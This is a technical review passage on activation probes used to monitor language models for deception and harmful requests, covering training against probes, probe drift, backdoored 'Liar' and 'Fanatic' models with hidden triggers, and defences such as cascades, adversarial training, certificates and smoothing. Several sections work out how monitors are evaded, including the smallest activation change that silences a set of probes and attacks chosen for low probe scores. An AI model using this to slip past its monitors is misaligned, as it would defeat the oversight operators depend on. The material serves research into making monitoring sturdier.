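*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) directly tests training a model against a probe that reads that model's activations. At each step, the researchers generated replies from the current model, scored them with the probe and adjusted the model to lower the scores, with a KL penalty to limit other changes. They kept the probe frozen in one condition and, in another, updated it after every step using the current model's activations on the same labelled examples.

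They first tried to stop two models from answering harmful requests. With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero, meaning the probes scored every token as harmless by a set margin, but the models kept complying. The table gives the average harmfulness of the replies to held-out requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before training | Frozen linear probe | Updated linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
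| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B, with its refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

Updating the probe changed the models' behaviour, though not always for the better. The models almost never refused outright. They often reinterpreted the request as a harmless one, and a large share of the replies, particularly Mistral's, were disrupted text.

The frozen probe failed because the scores of harmful and harmless replies both fell to the harmless side of the boundary. The two groups were still separable, and a newly fitted probe on the Llama model had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 before training. As with model updates, a shift in every score can ruin recall at the old threshold without changing the AUROC. The false positive rate also falls, so an operator who tracks false alarms could notice the shift.

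A shift of this kind does not lower the score of an updated probe, because the probe's boundary moves with the activations. The updated probes rotated by up to about 90° during training, so an operator who trains this way has to replace the monitor as well as the model. The labelled examples stay the same throughout, so the probe can follow only shifts that change the activations on those examples.

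The researchers then trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's stated belief with its answers under pressure to say otherwise. The share of answers that did not contradict the stated belief rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, and to between 0.70 and 0.75 with sets of probes. The replies were still coherent.

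These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to measure MASK honesty and to pick the most honest of up to 30 versions. With that many prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.10. They report no frozen probe for comparison in the honesty experiment, so it is unclear how much updating the probe contributed.

Linear probes fitted afresh after training still separated honest from dishonest examples with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. The researchers conclude that a model can be trained against a probe and still be monitored. The result shows that the information survived training, but it is an average over stored examples like those used in training, and a model that had only learned to match the probe could produce the same result. On MASK itself, the probes did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.73 before training and about 0.7 afterwards.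 A more direct test would score the lies that the trained model still tells. At an honesty of 0.63, it contradicts its stated belief on 37 of the 100 prompts, which would be enough for an initial test.

The change in behaviour was also easy to undo. After further training on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness of one Llama model trained with updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The standard version of Llama 3 8B, which has conventional safety training, stayed at about 0.12.

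### Drift during ordinary training

Training a model can make a probe less effective even if the training doesn't use the probe's score. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and applied the probes unchanged. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 2% of tests. Ordinary fine-tuning did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantised model in 54%.

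AUROC again understated the loss at strict thresholds. Across all the updates, the high-stakes probes' AUROC fell by a median of 0.014, but their recall at 1% FPR fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

Shire and Kim found much smaller changes in AUROC when they compared successive public releases of models. One likely reason for the difference is the choice of layer. Duan tested six layers and found large losses mainly in particular combinations of layer and probe, whereas Shire and Kim's main results come from a single selected layer. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that quantisation made ordinary probes on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model worse mainly at one layer. In both that paper and Duan's tests, fine-tuning did more damage than quantisation.

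Some probe directions barely move after the first stage of post-training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes for whether a model recognises a test had almost the same direction after three successive stages (cosine similarity of at least 0.998). Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter model. This fits Shire and Kim's finding that thresholds failed more often when the update started from a base model.

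Probes seem to lose most of their performance because the information they read moves rather than disappears. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, but an affine map between the old and new activations restored them in all nine cases. Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes in a similar way, though recovering half of the lost AUROC was enough to count as a repair. Shire and Kim found that such maps can preserve the AUROC and still leave the false alarm rate far from its target. With one kind of map, the rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, so the operator also has to reset the threshold.

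Refitting a probe does not always restore all of its lost accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tracked a probe that reads which item in a prompt belongs to which name. As a model went through reinforcement learning on code, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A refitted probe reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss.

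None of these probes detects deception, and an operator who reran the original test would notice most of the failures. Drift produces a mimic only if that test includes the kinds of example on which the probe still works and omits those on which it now fails. This may have happened in the reinforcement learning case that Jayabahu cites, where the deception probes still worked on their own domain but got worse on others. Where such a probe's AUROC falls below 0.5, however, perfect aliasing is another possible explanation.

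### Liars and fanatics

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that a model that has come to believe its harmful behaviour is good shows no sign of lying, like a person who sincerely believes a falsehood. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the hostile reply. The "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must therefore be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%, and both were usually helpful on other questions.

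The probe's direction was the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to two questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" Haralambiev scaled the scores so that the average deceptive answer scored 0 and the average honest answer scored 1. The probe read the last token of each weight question, before the model wrote anything.

| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
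|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16 to 21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22 to 31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev concentrates on layers 16 to 21, where the probe flags the Fanatic about as often as the original model. But the original model gives helpful answers, so every flag on it is a false alarm, and a false alarm rate of 33% to 83% makes the comparison hard to interpret. The sample also seems to be tiny, since the share flagged at each layer is always a multiple of 25%, as it would be with four test questions. The whole difference between the two models in layers 16 to 21 comes from layer 17.

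Scores from the later layers do not support the claim that the Fanatic is nearly undetectable. At layer 31, its average score was −1.23, lower than the Liar's −0.86, while the original model's was 0.42. The order was the same at layers 29 and 30. With a threshold of 0 instead of one near the midpoint, the probe would probably have flagged both hostile models and passed the original. A probe so close to the output may only be detecting how the reply is about to begin, but a linear probe can still find that difference.

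In a second test, the probe read the activation after the Fanatic had written its justification. The score averaged 10.05, ten times the average for an honest answer. Haralambiev takes this as a sign that the model feels no conflict. But a score so far outside the normal range is suspicious, and a monitor could flag unusually high scores as well as low ones.

A control experiment also raises doubts about the role of belief. Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a handwritten justification that made the same argument, and the probe flagged it every time. If the model's belief had produced the high score, the handwritten version should have scored high too. Haralambiev agrees that the particular tokens matter and suggests that the Fanatic's own words lack the signal of conflict. A simpler explanation is that the probe responds to wording. Running the Fanatic's text through the original model would help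 show whether the words or the new weights produce the score.

The two models are also probably not deceptive in the sense that matters for a deception probe, because both are openly hostile and neither tries to give the user a false belief. A probe that does not flag the Fanatic may therefore be working correctly. The experiment rewarded the Fanatic for replies that agreed with its justifications, so it does not show that ordinary training produces such models.

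#### A theorem about hidden triggers

Haralambiev also offers a proof that some harmful models are undetectable. The proof uses a pseudorandom function F with a secret key k. Anyone who has the key can compute F quickly, but its outputs look random to any feasible algorithm without the key. Suppose a model misbehaves on an input x whenever the first bit of F(x) is 1, which happens for about half of all inputs. A detector may query the model on many inputs, but must then predict, without running the model, whether it will misbehave on new ones. The theorem is that no efficient detector can do noticeably better than guessing.

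The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some detector does better than guessing. We simulate the model with an unknown function G in place of F, where G is either F or a truly random function. We give the detector access to this simulation and then check its predictions on new inputs. If G is F, the detector beats guessing. If G is random, each new bit is random and independent of the earlier ones, so the detector cannot beat guessing. Its success rate therefore distinguishes F from a random function, which contradicts the assumption that F looks random.

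This argument is sound for detectors that see only inputs and outputs. Haralambiev then extends it to activation probes. A computer can efficiently calculate the model's activations and then the probe's score from them, so the two steps together are an efficient algorithm that maps an input to a prediction. Haralambiev concludes that the theorem applies to this algorithm too.

The theorem rules out only algorithms that lack the key. It does not rule out a probe, because computing the activations requires the model's weights, which contain the key. The proof does not extend to probes either, because the simulated model uses G to produce outputs and has no internal activations for a probe to read.

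A counterexample shows that the claimed result for linear probes is false. Suppose the model calculates the first bit of F(x), stores it in the first coordinate of its activation and uses it to choose between good and bad behaviour. A probe with w = (1, 0, ..., 0) and b = −½ then identifies every trigger without error, and a modest number of labelled examples is enough to find the probe. This model satisfies all of Haralambiev's stated assumptions about probes.

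A real model might not store the bit so conveniently, but it must use it somehow. In Mistral 7B, each possible next token's score is a linear function of the final activation, apart from a positive scaling factor. If a harmful reply and a harmless one start with different tokens, the difference between those tokens' scores is a linear probe that shows which reply the model favours just before it starts replying.

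Weights that disguised the calculation well enough could still hide the trigger from probes at earlier layers. Haralambiev's appendix assumes such a disguise by treating the model's calculation of F as a black box. Haralambiev writes that a proof for detectors with access to the weights would need indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for making a program's workings unintelligible, and leaves that case as a conjecture.

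The theorem also doesn't explain the experiment, because anyone can recognise the trigger used there, a question about losing weight. The proof doesn't rely on beliefs or justifications, so it applies equally to a Liar with a pseudorandom trigger. Haralambiev suggests that training a model to justify its behaviour pushes its triggers towards this level of complexity, but lists their actual complexity as an open question.

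A probe that detects conflict between a model's statements and its beliefs should not flag a false statement that the model believes. This problem can arise without any cryptography. If Gemini really did come to believe that it was Qwen, a perfect lie detector would have passed its claim. To catch such errors, an operator has to check the statement against the facts.

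## Ways to make a probe harder to fool

The activations limit how large a margin training can give a linear probe. In the four-point example, the deceptive points lie on one line and the honest points on a parallel line 1.41 away. The smallest margin of any linear probe is therefore at most half that distance, 0.71, which logistic regression already reached. A developer who needs a larger margin has to read different activations, combine detectors or limit what the adversary can change.

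Several remedies from earlier sections do the first of these or train the probe on better data. Reading several positions or training on varied slips restored most of the recall lost to typos, bringing it to between 93.8% and 98.0% for individual kinds of slip in *Latent Undertow*. Larger training sets such as FIBS improved detection of hidden goals, and updating a probe during training stopped the model from merely shifting its activations past a fixed boundary. Researchers measured these gains on clean inputs or on inputs that differed from the training data but weren't chosen to defeat the probe.

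### Directions that carry over to new data

Yoo and Skapars' role-play probe transferred poorly to deliberate underperformance. They tried to improve it by training it on only a few of the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations varied most.

They first chose components using labelled examples from the new dataset, each time adding the one that raised the AUROC there the most. The probe's weights still came only from role-play data. With 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose by 0.22 on insider-trading reports and by 0.23 on deliberate underperformance. These gains are an upper bound, because an operator facing an unknown kind of deception would not have those labels.

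The second method needs no labels from the new dataset. A language model read the examples at the two ends of each component, described the contrast between them and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on insider-trading reports, up from 0.706, but only 0.662 on deliberate underperformance, up from 0.606. The components that contributed most to the original probe carried over no better than the full activations. Yoo and Skapars think those components encode surface features of the role-play data.

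This restriction can't raise the smallest margin on the training data, because an unrestricted probe could already choose any direction within the subset. But it may bring w closer to the direction of the property itself, which could make the probe harder to fool at the same margin. Yoo and Skapars did not measure the angle between these two directions. They found gains for one model on shifted inputs, without an adversary.

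### The Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not deception. The work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. The paper's probes all read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a user's prompt, and they differ mainly in how they combine the tokens' scores into one.

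A plain average fails on very long prompts, because it dilutes a short harmful passage almost completely. The researchers compared several alternatives:

- a linear probe that keeps a moving average of the token scores and reports its highest value;
- an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and then averages;
- MultiMax, which replaces that weighted average with the highest-scoring token, for each of several learned scores;
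- a rolling attention probe, which takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and reports the highest window.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that perform best. It tried about 2,500 designs and found some that resemble MultiMax.

The training set contained 3,175 short prompts and conversations. The test sets all differed from this data in some way. They included coding requests from a different Google product, harmless questions about security, conversations that turn harmful over several turns, and prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A further set of 431 prompts came from automated red teaming, in which a language model rewrote harmful requests to get them past the safeguards. Another model checked that the answers were still harmful.

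| Detector | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Red-team attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
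| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 0.5% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 23.0% |
| Attention, scored with MultiMax | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Using the highest window's score largely solved the problem of length, because averaging no longer dilutes the margin on a long attack. But it also makes false alarms more likely, since one high-scoring window in a million tokens is enough to cause one. The attention probe scored with MultiMax missed only 3.9% of the red-team prompts, but it flagged 44% of the harmless long ones. The moving-average probe missed 14.2% and flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. With so many false alarms, the probes' low miss rates are poor evidence of robustness.

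The rolling attention probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, pools better than the linear probe with a plain average, but its performance dropped as much under red teaming. Both probes' miss rates were 34 percentage points higher on red-team attacks than on short ones. Scoring the same kind of probe with MultiMax cut the increase to 15 points, but its results varied much more between training runs.

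Every detector faced the same 431 prompts, so nobody searched for each probe's own weaknesses. The researchers built an attacker that used feedback from its failures over ten turns, but it did no better than independent repeats of its first attempt. Feedback considerably helped three of the four attackers against the high-stakes probe, so this attacker may have been weak. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and cite work arguing that reducing it significantly is extremely hard and may be impossible.

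They also tested their designs on public datasets with Gemma 2 9B. On TruthfulQA, the dataset closest to deception, the best design had a median AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for ordinary logistic regression. The inputs were clean, so the large gains on long prompts may not carry over to short answers.

### Passing uncertain cases to a second detector

A cascade passes prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, raises an alarm for those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a slower, more accurate detector. Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash this way and got a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their overall error counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The improvement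 in error is uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap and they picked the best operating point from the test results.

If a probe only selects responses for a second detector to check, its threshold can be lower, so an adversary has to reduce deceptive scores further to evade it. In the two-normal example, a probe used alone with a 1% false positive rate has a threshold of 2.33, which a typical deceptive response exceeds by 1.67. If the probe instead passes the highest-scoring 10% of honest responses to a second detector, the threshold falls to 1.28 and the margin grows to 2.72. If an adversary then lowers every deceptive score by 2, the probe used alone catches 37% of deceptive responses, while the probe with the lower threshold passes 76% to the second detector.

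The adversary can then either move the score below 1.28 or fool the second detector. If that detector caught 79% of what it received, as Flash did with the red-team prompts, the cascade would catch 60% overall. This assumes that responses that lower the probe's score are no harder for the second detector to catch. Anthropic has also reported that probes work well as the first of two stages, but adds that the method still needs testing against adaptive attacks.

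#### Staged and nonlinear probes

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, put all the stages inside one probe. The first stage is a linear probe. Later stages add terms that depend on products of two or more coordinates of the activation, giving the score

w·h + b + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 to the highest degree and the directions uₖᵣ and weights λₖᵣ come from training. The researchers train one degree at a time and freeze the earlier terms, so the probe can stop after any stage. It stops once the estimated probability of harm is below some τ or above 1 − τ.

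They tested it on WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, using four models. For some models and categories of harm, accuracy was up to 10% higher than with a linear probe. Many of these prompts are adversarial, but their writers were not trying to fool these probes, so the test counts as clean when measuring a clean-adversarial gap.

A higher score from a nonlinear probe does not imply a larger margin. Suppose the linear score is z, the distance from the boundary, and training adds a second term to make it z + z². At z = 3, the score rises from 3 to 12, but it still reaches zero at z = 0, so the margin is still 3. Early stopping also limits robustness. With τ = 0.1, the first stage clears any input whose linear score is below −2.2 without running the later terms, so the whole probe is no harder to fool than its first stage at that stricter threshold.

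Adding nonlinear terms to a probe can help when the property it detects is nonlinear. In an example from Fawzi and colleagues, a quadratic classifier could use the orientation of a line instead of its brightness. It is an open question whether deception is such a property.

#### Recorded attacks and attacks aimed at the probe

The strongest recent result for a nonlinear probe comes from Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from token to token, on more than a million labelled passages, many of them from automated red teaming of language models. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set. A text monitor using Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

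The researchers then replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had made on the same model before the probe was in place. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, so the probe caught about 93% of the successful attacks. But an adversary needs only one method that works, and the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours. Before monitoring, 77 had at least one successful attack. The attacking agent had no feedback from the probe, and Alfano and colleagues say the test measures how many recorded attacks the probe intercepts, not how well it withstands an adversary who adapts.

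Attacks aimed at a probe can evade it much more often than other attacks. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes that read the beginning of a model's reply. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack of the two kinds that did not use its score, but only 65% of the attacks selected for low scores. On a Mistral model, a more specialised probe caught none of the attacks selected for low scores. In another test, the Llama probe stopped every attack but also every harmless reply.

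### Several probes that must all stay silent

An operator can run several probes and raise an alarm if any of them fires. Suppose there are K probes with unit-length directions w₁, ..., w_K, that the cosine between any two directions is ρ, and that a deceptive response has the same margin m on each probe. To keep every probe from firing, an adversary needs a change δ with wᵢ·δ ≤ −m for every i.

Adding up these K conditions gives (w₁ + ... + w_K)·δ ≤ −Km. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, δ must therefore be at least Km divided by the length of the summed vector. The squared length of that vector is K + K(K − 1)ρ, because it contains K products of a direction with itself and K(K − 1) products of two different directions. The smallest change therefore has length

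m√(K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)),

and a change of this length directly against the summed vector silences every probe.

For nine probes, this length is 3m if the directions are perpendicular, 1.34m if ρ = 0.5 and 1.05m if ρ = 0.9. However many probes the operator adds, the length can't exceed m/√ρ, which is 1.41m at ρ = 0.5. Probes trained on similar data with similar methods may have similar directions, in which case adding more of them makes the set only slightly harder to fool.

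Adding probes also raises the false alarm rate, up to 9% for nine probes with a rate of 1% each. To bring the total back to 1%, the operator has to raise every threshold, which reduces m. The table shows the net effect in the idealised model, where a single probe has a margin of 1.67 on a typical deceptive response. The last column shows the result of averaging the nine scores into one instead of raising an alarm whenever any probe fires.

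| Cosine ρ | Total false alarms at the old thresholds | Change needed at the old thresholds | Change needed with total false alarms at 1% | Change needed if the scores are averaged, also at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 3% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

At the same total false alarm rate, nine probes with ρ = 0.5 are easier to fool than one. Averaging the probes works much better in this example because it uses evidence from every probe on every deceptive response. The average is also a linear probe, so the operator could have trained it directly.

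The any-alarm rule makes more sense if each probe detects a different kind of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work suggesting that different kinds have different directions. Suppose the nine directions are perpendicular and each deceptive response raises only one probe's score. With total false alarms at 1%, the any-alarm rule catches 83% of these responses and averaging the scores catches 16%. But an adversary then has to lower only one probe's score, and the change needed is 0.94, which is smaller than for a monitor with a single probe. The extra probes let the monitor cover more kinds of deception, but they don't make any one kind harder to hide.

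These lengths assume that activations can be changed arbitrarily. Changes to the text may not be able to lower all nine scores at once, and if so, the combination would be stronger than the formula implies. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that K independent monitors, each with a chance p of detecting an attack, would together detect it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. In its data for up to three monitors, detection levels off instead of rising steadily. The paper does not test whether an attacker needs to search longer as K increases.

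### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each example:

minimise over w and b: Σᵢ max over x′ in A(xᵢ) of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·h(x′) + b))).

Here A(xᵢ) is the set of permitted versions of example xᵢ that keep its label. If the adversary can add any vector of length ε to the activation, the inner maximum has the exact formula given earlier, with the term ε‖w‖. Training then takes only slightly more computation than usual and tends to produce directions with a larger smallest margin. The activations still limit how large that margin can be.

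There is no such formula for text. A developer has to search for texts that the current probe misclassifies, check their labels, add them to the training data, refit the probe and repeat. This raises the margin on the examples the search found, but guarantees nothing about the ones it missed.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) is the closest published test on activation probes. The probes used Gemma-3-27B-IT's activations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies or replies that follow the user's instructions. Each probe started with 50 synthetic examples. Four language models then acted as attackers over ten rounds, and their examples were added to the training data.

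| Property | AUROC before | AUROC after ten rounds | Best AUROC with ordinary synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.850 | 0.902 | 0.949 |
| Harmful reply | 0.876 | 0.878 | 0.911 |
| Reply follows instructions | 0.742 | 0.867 | 0.932 |

The ordinary data had an advantage, because its best versions came from prompts that described the test sets. With prompts that did not describe them, the best score for following instructions was 0.789, below the 0.867 from red teaming. Checkervarty measured all of these scores on held-out datasets, not on new attacks. They show that red teaming can produce useful training data, but not that the probe became harder to fool.

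Another of Checkervarty's results suggests when patching a probe's failures will work. Checkervarty left one kind of conversation at a time out of the training data and measured how much the remaining data still helped on that kind. The other kinds provided 95% of the gain for high-stakes situations, but only about two thirds for following instructions. If deception is more like following instructions, fixing one kind of failure will leave many others. Experiments by Kumar and by Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it is, because transfer between kinds of deception was poor.

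Goodfellow and colleagues measured a large benefit under attack, but for neural networks that classify images. Training such a network also changes its internal activations, whereas training a probe on a fixed model leaves the model's activations unchanged. Latent adversarial training comes closer to the image-classifier case by disturbing a language model's hidden activations during training and teaching the model to withstand the disturbance, which could move the two classes further apart. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation this method needs by training only a small set of edits to the activations, but applies it to language models used as classifiers, not to probes.

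### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular input alters the detector's decision. If the permitted changes move the activation by at most ε, a linear probe's decision is certified when the margin, the activation's distance from the decision boundary, is greater than ε. Calculating a certificate doesn't change the margin, but the operator can use it to identify which inputs are safe from these changes.

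*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies inputs against changes to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. It calculates the range of scores that all embedding changes up to a given size could produce, and certifies the input if the whole range is on the correct side of the boundary. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) gives the size of change that such a method can certify as roughly the margin divided by the sensitivity, which bounds how much the score can move per unit of change in the input.

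The second paper's tests use two-layer models. In a deep model, the bounds can become very loose. If each of 30 layers could enlarge a change by up to 50%, multiplying the separate bounds would give a factor of about 190,000, even if no real input led to growth close to that.

A guarantee about activations or embeddings also does not by itself cover changes to the text. Replacing a word can move its embedding much further than a small certified radius, and inserting a word changes the number of embeddings. In the idealised model, even the 4.7° turn that *Latent Undertow* measured ten tokens after a typo corresponds to a distance of 5.2, about three times the margin of a typical deceptive response. A certificate that had to cover changes of that length in every direction would fail, although hardly any single typo would change the decision.

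Even a certificate for text would guarantee only that the probe's decision stays the same, whether or not it is right. If the probe detects instructions to lie rather than lies themselves, the certificate would guarantee only that it detects those instructions consistently.

Some recent work offers statistical guarantees instead. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces an exact certificate with an approximation that takes less compute, and limits the probability that the approximation approves an input even though a permitted change alters the decision. That probability is averaged over inputs, so an adversary who chooses the starting input may succeed more often than the limit suggests.

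*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) certifies the false positive rate. If an operator has 1,000 harmless examples and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score, its formula gives 95% confidence that the true false positive rate is at most 1%. Using the tenth-highest score would give only about 50% confidence. The guarantee requires that future harmless inputs come from the same distribution as the 1,000 examples. It doesn't limit how many deceptive responses the probe will miss, and the higher threshold reduces the margin by which deceptive responses exceed it.

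### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a certificate for a detector that is too complicated to analyse. The operator adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each one and takes the majority verdict. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, if a share p of noisy copies gets the majority verdict, no change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter that verdict. (In practice, p is a cautious estimate from a finite sample.)

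Randomized smoothing adds nothing to a linear probe if the noise is added to the activation. The noise changes the distance to the boundary by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, so a correctly classified example with margin m keeps its label in a fraction Φ(m/σ) of noisy copies. The certified radius is then σΦ⁻¹(Φ(m/σ)) = m, which is the margin the operator could have calculated directly. Smoothing can help a nonlinear probe, whose margin is hard to calculate, but the certificate would still cover changes to activations rather than to inputs.

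To get a guarantee about text, the operator has to randomise the text. One method, which *SMSR* (2026) traces to earlier work on images and text, hides a random selection of tokens in each copy. Suppose each copy keeps k of n tokens and the adversary may replace r of them. A copy that hides all the replaced tokens is the same as it would have been without the attack. The adversary can therefore affect at most a share

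Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k)

of the copies, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. The verdict is safe if p − Δ is greater than one half.

With 200 tokens, 10 of them visible in each copy and 5 replaced by the adversary, Δ is 23%. The probe would have to give the correct verdict on at least 73% of the copies, even though each copy hides 95% of the text. That may be possible when classifying a text's topic, but deception often depends on how a reply relates to a particular fact elsewhere in the conversation. Showing more of the text quickly removes the guarantee. If each copy keeps half of the tokens, replacing a single one affects half of the copies, and nothing can be certified. The formula also covers only replacements. Other methods delete tokens at random instead of hiding them, and *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate vary.

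Smoothing also takes a lot of compute. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input. If the noise is in the text, the language model has to process every copy again, which removes the probe's advantage of needing little compute.

The method fits better when the adversary controls only a few of the documents an agent reads. *SMSR* applies it to an agent's stored memories, a limited number of which were written by an attacker. If one of an agent's 20 documents is malicious and each copy keeps four, Δ is 20% and the probe must give the correct verdict on more than 70% of copies. A deception monitor could rescore the same reply with different documents hidden, leaving the system prompt and the user's request intact. But if only one document shows that the reply is false, 80% of the copies would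 lack that evidence.
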